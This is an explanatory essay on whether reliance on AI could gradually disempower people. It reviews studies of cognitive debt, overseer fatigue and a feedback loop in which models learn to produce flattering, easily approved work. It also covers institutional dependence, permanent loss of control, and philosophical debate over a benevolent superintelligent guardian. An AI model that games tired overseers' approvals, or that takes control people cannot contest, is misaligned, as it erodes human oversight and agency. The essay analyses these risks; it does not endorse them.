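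In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays over four months, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, and recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG). ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. People who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided still seemed less engaged, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

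Lower brain activity during the task is weak evidence of harm. Someone taking the lift has a slower pulse than someone climbing the stairs, but not necessarily a weaker heart. Only the switch to unaided writing bears on lasting effects, and just 18 people took part in that session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. *Cognitive Debt*, a review that otherwise presents such findings as alarming, cautions that the sample was small and that selection may have affected the results. In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that its results could be interpreted more conservatively.

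### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Fading skills would do the most damage in people whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an AI agent weakens the judgement needed to supervise it. Users receive approval requests faster than anyone can properly review them, so they get tired and start approving by reflex. They also do less of the underlying work, so they become less able to recognise a bad plan.

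Their approvals may then feed back into training. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training will strengthen whatever people approve, including confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs would make it even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, though the strength of the evidence varies a lot from step to step.

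| Link | Evidence | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| People approve an agent's actions without examining them | Experiments on automation bias, and developers' accounts of their own work with agents | Measured for simpler systems, mostly self-reported for agents |
| Relying on AI weakens the skills needed for checking | Experiments with learners, and conflicting studies of doctors | Measured for learners over short periods, uncertain for experts |
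| Careless approvals enter training as signs of success | Developers commonly use human feedback and track how users respond | The practice is real, but the damage to training is conjecture |
| Models learn to produce work that tired people will approve | Users prefer models that flatter them | Conjecture for agents |
| That work weakens people's judgement further | No direct test | Conjecture |

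Mitchell and colleagues sum up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". That claim goes further than the evidence for the second link, because most of the studies tested people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised an agent. A supervisor who asks why the agent did something may even learn from it, as the two programmers did when they questioned the AI about its code.

The step from approvals to training is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found that user ratings favoured potentially disempowering conversations, which is consistent with the loop, but the scoring model neither strongly favoured nor penalised them. Developers also increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, so approvals from tired people may come to matter less. Mitchell and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because people would then have less chance to correct the models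 through feedback.

People may also learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also think AI is changing too fast for people to keep up. This second point is weaker than the first, because people who use agents every day have many chances to learn how the agents behave, if they find out about the mistakes.

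### Didn't people say this about calculators?

People have long worried that tools would weaken their minds. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. People later had similar fears about the printing press, the calculator and the search engine, and civilisation survived them all. Socrates may have been right about memory, since few people today can recite a long poem, but they seldom need to because they have books.

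*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to think AI is different from earlier tools such as calculators. Earlier tools took over one limited function, such as arithmetic, and left people to judge what to do with the results, but AI can take over the judging too. AI companies often profit when people use their products more, while a calculator's maker earns nothing from extra use. Many AI systems also adapt to their users, unlike calculators.

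The point about judgement matters most for the loan officer. Her bank bought the model to process loans, not to keep her engaged, and Margondai and colleagues accept that some systems remember nothing about their users. But if she stops judging the model's recommendations, she loses the ability to notice when they go wrong.

Earlier tools weren't always harmless either. *Cognitive Debt* cites research by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory. The correlation was only about −0.2, so navigation use statistically accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in spatial memory.

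Pilots who rely on an autopilot may not be able to take over when it disconnects. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. *Cognitive Debt* attributes the crash to over-reliance on automation. One crash can't show how common the problem is, and automation has prevented many others. But the crew faced the kind of rare emergency that worried Bainbridge. Airlines still use autopilots, but they respond to this risk by making pilots practise in simulators.

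### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing a skill does little harm if people can check the result without it. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that €400 each is too much for pizza, because estimating is a separate skill. Programmers can probably also safely forget much of a language's exact punctuation. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because people can easily correct such errors with an AI query or a web search.

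The ability to recognise a bad answer is much more valuable. The loan officer needs to know what a healthy bakery's accounts look like, which figures people tend to fake, and when a case is too unusual for the model. It seems doubtful that beginners can develop this ability without doing the work themselves. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have learned debugging by making their own mistakes, and junior staff in many professions learn what good work looks like by doing the simple cases that AI now handles.

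How much a lost skill matters also depends on how soon people might need it. Margondai and colleagues accept that people can relearn faded skills fairly quickly, but point out that an emergency may not allow the time. A pilot may have a few minutes. A bank that stopped trusting its model could probably pause lending for some weeks while its older officers got back into practice. That wouldn't work once those officers had retired, because their successors would never have learned the skill.

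An organisation can also lose its understanding of how its own work is done, even if its people keep their general skills. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes how Storey applies the term "cognitive debt" to software teams that no longer share an understanding of the system they maintain. Similarly, a bank could hire a skilled loan officer from a competitor and still have nobody who knew why its own model had rejected half the local bakeries.

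The studies of doctors, students and programmers all used tasks with a right answer, so they can't show whether people get worse at choosing their own goals. Human agency depends on that ability at least as much as on checking AI's work. The loan officer might lose her skill at predicting who will default and still be able to weigh how much risk the bank should take. But for that she would need some idea of how a refusal affects a family, which loan officers have mostly learned by dealing with applicants.

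## How could dependence spread through economies and states, and could it be reversed?

A bank whose loan officers have lost their judgement can still recover if another bank has skilled officers to spare. The fourth step of the argument is that competition pushes the other banks into the same position, along with ministries, newspapers and armies. The fifth is that people can no longer get out of it.

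Kulveit and colleagues argue for both steps in detail, starting with an explanation of why economies, cultures and states serve ordinary people as well as they do.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they don't claim that any present institution does so fully or fairly. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment arises because institutions can't run without people, and so have to keep them fed, trained and more or less willing.

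People who buy coffee influence the coffee trade without trying to. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply the coffee because they want to be paid, and customers can pay because somebody pays for their work too. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

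States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that in South Korea and Taiwan, even autocratic governments had to invest in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. A dictator also needs security forces that follow orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops didn't storm the Russian parliament.

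Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment does more than explicit alignment to keep economies and states serving human interests, and that people overlook it because they have never seen either system without it. That also makes the claim hard to test. Elections and strikes happen in countries that depend on their people, so nobody knows how well they would work in a country that didn't.

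An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, argues that the theory assumes institutions are aligned enough today for people to correct them. If that assumption is wrong, much of the reasoning built on it needs to be reconsidered. In a country whose government already ignores its citizens, for example, people have less influence to lose to AI, and restoring the old arrangements would fix very little.

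### A bank that keeps its loan officers

Suppose every bank in a country except one lets an AI model decide on loans. At that one bank, an officer still studies each application in full, which costs €400 and takes a week. The other banks spend €10 per application and answer within minutes.

On a €200,000 mortgage, €400 is 0.2% of the loan, and some customers would happily pay that for a person who listens. But the old bank could not compete on a €2,000 used-car loan, where €400 is 20%. Competition would therefore remove human review from small, frequent decisions long before large ones.

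Slowness may hurt the old bank more than cost does. A couple bidding for a house against other buyers will take the first loan they can get. Many of the applicants still waiting after a week are people the faster banks have turned down. The old bank therefore gets riskier applicants than its rivals, and its officers have to assess risk more accurately than the rivals' models just to match the rivals' losses.

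Kulveit and colleagues describe several further pressures on such a bank. Investors favour its rivals, which can grow by renting more computing power, while the old bank has to recruit and train people. It also has to pay payroll taxes and follow employment law for every officer, and few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI systems. Students see where the jobs are going and choose other careers, sometimes before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Good officers become scarce, and the cost of a review rises from €400 to €500.

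They expect firms with strict human oversight to face "a significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive, but they don't estimate its size. For the old bank, the size depends on how good the officers are. If a default costs the bank €50,000, a €400 review pays for itself by preventing one default in every 125 applications, as long as it doesn't also turn away good customers. An officer who introduces more errors than she corrects won't recover the cost of her reviews. The fourth step therefore depends heavily on the first, and competition would tend to preserve human review wherever people still improved on the AI's decisions.

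The old bank might also benefit from having kept its own officers if its rivals all use similar models and those models all misjudge the same recession. But it has to survive until then, and a bank can lose customers for many years before such a recession comes.

A law could require every bank to keep full human review, so that none lost business by doing it. But the banks would have a reason to lobby against the law, or to satisfy it with a signature from someone who hadn't read the file. Foreign banks might not have to follow it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value such a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it.

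### States that no longer need their citizens

As AI replaces loan officers and many other workers, the government collects less income tax and more tax on company profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which relies on oil revenue or other income that depends little on its citizens' work. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that relied on taxing AI profits would similarly have less to lose by neglecting schools or restricting the vote.

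Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Other democracies could also have strong institutions when they enter an AI economy. But an oil state still needs people to staff its police, army and offices, and AI could take over much of that work. Oil states therefore show only what may happen when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes but still needs their cooperation.

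Governments would have good reasons to automate these jobs. AI can process tax returns all night, and if the government controls it, it won't take bribes, build a rival power base or refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that kept people in these roles might worry about falling behind its neighbours, as the old bank falls behind its competitors, and in defence the consequences could be much worse than lost customers.

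Elections could continue as a state became dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country where politicians still vote on every law but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. The politicians would be in the same position as the loan officer, and voters could replace them without changing who had real authority.

### How losses could reinforce one another

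Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions keep one another in check can also spread the loss of human agency. Governments regulate companies, voters remove governments, and public opinion restrains both, but companies can also influence governments and the public. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. A company that earned more by replacing people with AI could likewise spend some of the profit on making the replacement easier.

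A sensible remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays every former loan officer a generous income. The officers live well, but they now depend on the government for their income instead of funding it through their taxes. The government could threaten to cut their payments, and they would no longer have taxes or labour to withhold in return.

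Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that this would leave people powerless. In many countries they live largely on state payments, and politicians are afraid to upset them because they vote in large numbers. Voting, a form of explicit alignment, seems to protect them well even though the state no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depend on everyone else's work, and that most workers expect to become pensioners.

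Culture is the hardest of the three areas to describe precisely. Until recently, ideas could spread only through people, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write and spread ideas too, and text they generate ends up in the training data of later models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this text became part of later training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting are enough to make models from other companies behave similarly.

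Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading. The example is far from a culture that no longer serves people, but it does show, on a small scale, that a pattern can persist because machines can easily reproduce it.

### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or grow richer but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

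Relative disempowerment could happen without anyone losing money. Suppose a household and an AI-run company each have investments that earn 10% a year. The household spends four percentage points of that return and reinvests six, while the company reinvests everything. After 20 years, the household has 3.2 times its original wealth and the company has 6.7 times. The household's wealth has fallen by just over half relative to the company's.

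The family in this example might not care, and it isn't obvious that they should. They would notice if they wanted the same piece of land as the company, or if the company spent part of its fortune on a political campaign.

Absolute disempowerment would require further changes, such as AI-run businesses outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers no longer making things that only people need because other customers pay better. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. They quote a 2024 estimate by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, of a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. His estimate is a personal guess about events with no precedent. People would starve in a rich economy only if governments let it happen, so this outcome depends on both wages and political control failing.

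### When would the loss be permanent?

People often hand over decisions and take them back when they are unhappy with the result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish this from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. This could happen while people are healthy and prosperous. To avoid it, people need to be able to challenge decisions, change the goals and revise the arrangement, but they don't need to supervise every action.

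The paper is conceptual and has no data, but it offers a useful test of whether people could take a decision back from AI in practice, whatever their formal rights. Whether a bank could take loan decisions back from a model, for example, depends on its people, systems and bargaining power.

| | The bank can take the decision back | The bank is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| People | Experienced officers still work at the bank or at a competitor | The last experienced officers have retired |
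| Systems | Staff can process loans without the model, and practise doing so | Every record and deadline assumes that the model is running |
| Bargaining power | The bank needs the customers, workers or voters who want a change | The bank can ignore everyone who wants a change |

Dependence is slow to reverse once expertise is lost. Suppose a country needs 400 loan officers, and each experienced officer can train two beginners over three years, so the number of officers triples every three years. If 100 officers remain, the country will have enough after six years, but if only ten remain, it will take twelve. If none remain, people would have to relearn the job from textbooks and old files. That would be hard but possible, since people invented lending without anyone to teach them.

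The harder problem may be keeping services running in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system and still find it very hard to do, because it has no replacement. A country could probably manage for a few months without new mortgages but not without electricity, so an AI-run power grid with no manual alternative would be much harder to give up than an AI-run bank. A backup also has to be independent of the main system, because if both rely on the same data centre, they may fail together.

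Bargaining power matters most for whether the loss is permanent, because someone has to insist on paying to reverse it. Workers have often won changes by striking, but a strike by loan officers whom a bank no longer needed would only save the bank their wages. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes a 2026 paper in which Subramanyam Sahoo likewise expects resistance to become steadily less possible as people's abilities decline.

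As long as votes still count, though, a parliament could order the banks to rebuild a human profession at whatever cost. The loss would be permanent only if elections stopped working too. Kulveit and colleagues think they might, because the economy, culture and the state would all be weakening one another. This is possible, but nobody has measured how strong these links are, and they would have to be strong in every country that might otherwise change course. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that people's failure to regain control by some date doesn't prove they never could.

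### AI as normal technology

The best-known opposing view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" appeared in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their thesis, arguing that a long causal chain lies between an improvement in AI's abilities and any effect on society. In their view, benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, rather than when a company develops it, which gives people many opportunities to intervene.

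*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, explains that Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI's ability from its power. In their view, power depends on institutions, incentives and rules, while people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable AI will be more powerful. For example, a highly capable lending model has very little power if the bank only lets it check that the payslips are in the file.

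In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said he expects the reorganisation of work around AI to take decades, and he thinks it has barely begun. He compared it to the electrification of factories. Owners first used electricity as a replacement for the steam engine and gained little. They took 40 years to learn to redesign the whole factory around electric power. One obstacle for AI is reliability. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A model that gets 70% of loan decisions right is useful if the bank knows which 70%, but much less useful if it may fail on any of them.

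Narayanan also points to jobs that AI was supposed to eliminate. Employment of radiologists has grown since a famous prediction that they would soon disappear, and employment of translators has held roughly steady although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. In software, he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, which AI isn't reducing. He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

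These examples are good evidence against sudden mass unemployment. They are weaker evidence that people will stay in control, because employment figures measure how many people work, not what decisions they make. A bank could employ as many loan officers as ever while all of them approved whatever the software recommended. The crane comparison is weak for a similar reason, since a crane operator can see when the load is heading for a wall, but the loan officer can't tell when a recommendation is unsound.

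People could also lose control gradually even if they adopt AI slowly. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and the process they describe could take decades. More time helps only if people use it to keep decisions they would otherwise hand to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and professional standards to help with this. They have evidence that institutions can resist new technology for decades, since air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken these barriers over time, and dkalish thinks the pursuit of profit and the AI race between the United States and China will do so.

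The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan says that a world where AI owned and ran companies would be "dystopian" even if the AI were aligned. He also warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. He believes people can avoid such a future but will need policy and politics to do it, and he doesn't claim success is guaranteed. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. The prescription may well be right, but that doesn't mean governments will follow it, especially if they are coming to depend on AI themselves.

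Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions may already be failing. In 2025 they expected that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased charitable donations by three times as much as professional canvassers did. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, so the result doesn't settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, though they doubt that even this would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

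### Would everyone's own AI protect them?

If AI is aligned, it can work for ordinary people too. A borrower's AI could bargain with the bank's, and a voter's AI could read a 2,000-page tax bill and explain who would pay more.

Paul Christiano's "The strategy-stealing assumption" (2019) sets out a version of this idea. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AI controls 1%. If the people have aligned AI that is just as capable, they could form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the misaligned AI, and each group could copy whatever the misaligned AI did to gain influence. Each group should then do about as well as the misaligned AI, so people would keep roughly 99% of the influence. Christiano treated this as an assumption to examine and discussed several ways it could fail. He was thinking of competition with misaligned AI, but the same reasoning suggests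 that people with good AI agents could defend their share of a gradually changing economy.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that each AI can do exactly what its user asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. For example, every customer of the old bank might ask an AI to find the best interest rate, and every AI might move the money to a bank that has dropped human review. The customers would get the rate they asked for, but their withdrawals would together close the only bank with human loan officers, which many of them would have liked to keep. Aligned personal AI could therefore intensify the competition in the fourth step.

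AI agents could also make cooperation easier. A million savers can't realistically negotiate with one another today, but their AI agents might quickly arrange for enough savers to stay with the old bank. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their suggestions. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on whether people ask their AI for the best rate or for help keeping the bank open.

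A bigger difficulty is that Christiano's assumption protects only the share people already have. For most people, much of that share is their ability to earn a wage. If a household has no savings and loses its wages, even an excellent AI agent has little to defend. Owners of land and stock are safer, but perhaps not by much. Kulveit and colleagues cite an example from a 2025 essay by Millidge. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

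People also can't copy every strategy. To keep up with the AI-run company that reinvested all its returns, the household would have to do the same and spend nothing, which is impossible because families have to buy food.

### What current figures show

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is the kind of change we would expect if the fourth step is right. Anthropic competes hard with other AI companies, which gives it a strong reason to hand over work quickly. But the estimate doesn't show that competition caused the rise. Claude also improved during those months, and researchers might have given it more work even if Anthropic had no competitors.

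The figure also doesn't measure control, since people supervise the work and may still choose the tasks and reject the results. Anthropic may be able to return within weeks to the way it worked in February, in which case it has delegated a lot but isn't stuck. The figure also covers many kinds of task. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the title of an essay from the same month that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In *at a glance*, a list of their essays, they describe it as early evidence from two case studies.

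The share of income that goes to workers is the most relevant figure for the wider economy. In 2026, employee pay and benefits made up about half of US gross domestic income. Kulveit and colleagues cite 60%, but their figure is a share of GDP and comes from a different measure, which also counts some of what self-employed people earn. The two figures therefore don't show that workers' share has fallen by ten points.

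Workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. If their pay starts at 50% of total income and grows by 3% while total income grows by 5%, their share drops to about 49%. AI could also lower the share without replacing any workers, because the companies that sell chips and computing power are making enormous profits. Weaker unions or higher rents could lower it even without AI. To attribute the fall to automation, economists would need to show at least that the share fell faster in industries that had automated more work with AI, and that other differences between those industries didn't explain the faster fall.

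Rising wages wouldn't refute the theory. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do every task, which makes wages a poor early warning. They would rather track how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. A bank could count last year's loans for which nobody read the file, but the national accounts record only the bank's wages and profits.

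## Is dependence bad if the AI serves people well?

Suppose all five steps of the argument hold, but the AI that people end up depending on is aligned and very good at its work. The bank's model refuses fewer honest borrowers and makes fewer bad loans than the loan officers did. Nobody at the bank can check it or do without it, but borrowers are still better off, and it isn't obvious that they have anything to complain about.

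### The case for depending on AI

People already depend on experts they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) said he believed many things without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He argued that such beliefs can be rational. If you have good reason to think that a doctor has good reason for a diagnosis, then you have good reason to believe it too, even if you can't follow the doctor's reasoning and lack the talent to learn how. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society discovered more. Hardwig considered Kant's advice to think for oneself a romantic ideal, because anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

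Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. He noted that many authors of such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He also held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert aren't evidence for the expert's claim. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this view but accepts that experts need one another.

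Some people would happily depend on AI for much more than knowledge. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as wanting to "be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Iain M. Banks imagined a more dignified version in his Culture novels. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the major ships and settlements, nobody needs money, and people live for about 400 years in perfect health, doing much as they please.

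One reader, commenting on *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay critical of the Culture, defends the Minds by arguing that people need protection from one another. The reader argues that human civilisations have collapsed mainly because some people sought glory through war, and that a guardian that held such people back would leave most others freer. Small countries wouldn't have to fear larger neighbours, and workers who no longer had to worry about money could leave bullying bosses.

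On this view, people who turned down the guardian would still depend on officials, employers and doctors, who make more mistakes and have interests of their own. If the guardian offered longer, safer and freer lives, it would look foolish to refuse it out of pride and much worse to refuse it on behalf of a sick child.

Hardwig limited his argument to claims for which there is evidence, such as whether a bakery will repay its loan, so it gives no reason to let an expert settle what people should want. He also allowed laypeople to refuse to defer when an expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Other experts can catch these problems by testing the arguments themselves, and laypeople benefit without taking part. Whether it is equally reasonable to trust AI depends partly on who would catch the same problems in an AI.

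### Which checks on experts would survive?

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the opinions of other experts. Most of this evidence would help less if the experts were all AI systems with similar training.

A layperson usually can't judge experts' technical claims, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while another doesn't. Goldman warned that quick, polished answers are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters can give them whether or not they are right. AI systems also answer quickly and smoothly, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could hardly tell an AI's false claims from its true ones.

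Agreement among experts is worth much less when they share their mistakes. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. To see why, let H be the claim that a bakery will repay its loan, and let X and Y stand for a first and a second AI system each endorsing the bakery. Their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

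[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second fraction compares how often Y goes along with X when X is right and when X is wrong.

Suppose a bakery is as likely to repay as not, and X endorses 90% of the bakeries that will repay and 10% of those that won't. The first fraction is then 9, so X's endorsement alone raises the chance of repayment from 50% to 90%. How much Y adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as X.

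| The second AI system | Second fraction | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Is equally accurate and errs independently | 0.90/0.10 = 9 | 98.8% |
| Had similar training, and endorses 95% of the good bakeries and 60% of the bad ones that X endorsed | 0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.6 | 93.4% |
| Is a copy of X | 1/1 = 1 | 90.0% |

The 60% is invented, but a bank could estimate the real figure from old loans. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself remains an appropriate ideal for experts. Goldman's formula suggests one reason, since the public gains very little from a second expert who merely follows the first.

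A layperson can often find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. People can likewise learn which company owns an AI system and how that company makes money. This helps less if every available system comes from a company that profits when people rely on AI. Outsiders also struggle to spot a bias that runs through a whole field, and AI systems trained in similar ways could easily share one.

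Credentials rest on the judgement of whoever awards them, so they would mean little if AI systems set and marked one another's exams.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can make today. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An AI that keeps predicting eclipses correctly or repairing engines can earn trust this way from people who don't understand its methods. But nobody can check how a town would have fared under a different plan, or how someone's life would have gone in another career. Track records are therefore least useful for the sweeping decisions a guardian would make.

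People can also leave an expert they distrust, but switching from one AI to another achieves little if both make the same mistakes, and giving up AI altogether requires people who can still do the work. Laypeople have sometimes challenged experts instead. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) cites ACT UP, a group of AIDS activists, as evidence that even marginalised people can do this successfully in highly technical fields, though probably only with a lot of work and on a narrow range of questions. But the activists had two advantages that people challenging an AI might lack. They could learn enough medicine to argue with the researchers, and the researchers needed patients for their trials.

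The comparison with human experts therefore supports relying on AI mainly where people can easily see the results and rival systems make different mistakes. Even if an AI were perfect, people would need these checks to find that out.

### Can a kind AI be a master?

Some philosophers would object to the guardian even if it never made a mistake. In the republican tradition of political thought (unrelated to the American party), freedom means not being dominated. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. Philip Pettit, a leading modern republican, gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. Pettit thinks laws can restrict people without dominating them, as long as people can effectively contest those laws.

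Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to an AI far more intelligent than people. A friendly one might ask people what they want and listen carefully to the answer. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, but Sparrow assumes, like much of the literature on superintelligence, that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power. People would be safe only because it didn't want to hurt them. He compares them to the pets of a kind owner, and expects them to have a strong incentive to please the AI in case it turned against them.

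Designers might try to make an AI that couldn't want to do harm. Sparrow admits that such an AI would push republican intuitions to their limits, but he doubts that anyone could impose this constraint on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether something with fixed desires would count as an agent. An AI with one unchangeable idea of people's interests would also be dangerous if that idea were wrong. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

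Many AI systems may have no will of their own, and it would be odd to say that such a system dominates anyone. A river can ruin a farmer, but it doesn't dominate the farmer, because it makes no choices. If a lending model is like the river, power over the bank's customers belongs to the people who can change the model's instructions, whether they work for the bank, the AI company or the government. Those people dominate the customers if nobody can hold them to account, even if the model's decisions are perfect and they never change its instructions. The remedies are then familiar, such as courts, elections and a right of appeal. If nobody could change the model, then on the republican view nobody would dominate the customers, though they would depend on the model just as much.

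Luck's main reply is that people shouldn't want to be free of all domination. He imagines a corrupted future humanity that plans to attack alien civilisations to protect its life of luxury. An AI able to stop the attack would dominate humanity, but it would be better to have than one that could never act against human interests. Parents also have power over their children that the children can't control, and few people would want to abolish it. Luck adds that Sparrow's reasoning would count equally against wanting God to exist, though not everyone would find that absurd. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God.

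The guardian's defenders could also say it would free people from many human masters. Pettit himself wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the kind of state he wanted.

However, Luck's examples don't justify a full guardian. The AI in his story protects others from humanity; it doesn't run people's lives for their own good. Good parents, meanwhile, prepare their children to do without them. Luck claims only that the loss of freedom wouldn't make a friendly superintelligence bad if it interfered only when this was right, not that such an AI would be good overall. A republican would answer that nobody could hold the AI to that condition. This objection applies even to an AI that behaves perfectly, unless people keep the power to overrule it.

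### Choosing and achieving for oneself

John Stuart Mill cared about what guidance does to the person who receives it. In *On Liberty* (1859), he granted that others might guide someone along a good path and keep them out of harm's way, but asked what that person would then be worth as a human being. He also imagined machines in human form that built houses, fought battles and said prayers, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

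A perfect AI would weaken most of Mill's reasons for letting people choose for themselves. He thought people usually know their own circumstances best, but an AI might know them better. He also thought societies discover better ways to live by letting people try different ones, but an AI might find these ways without the failed attempts. People's judgement would still fade without use, as Mill warned, though they would have less need of it. The AI would not weaken his remaining reason, that a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself.

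Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, is more concerned with achievement. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help to defeat a witch, but the lion Aslan could have defeated her without them. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds make the people of the Culture unnecessary in the same way. Anyone who wants something can ask a Mind for it, so nobody needs to become more capable. People play complicated games that have no lasting consequences, and they do good works that any Mind could do better. He suggests that people who could have the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds might prefer to live without them and remain the main characters.

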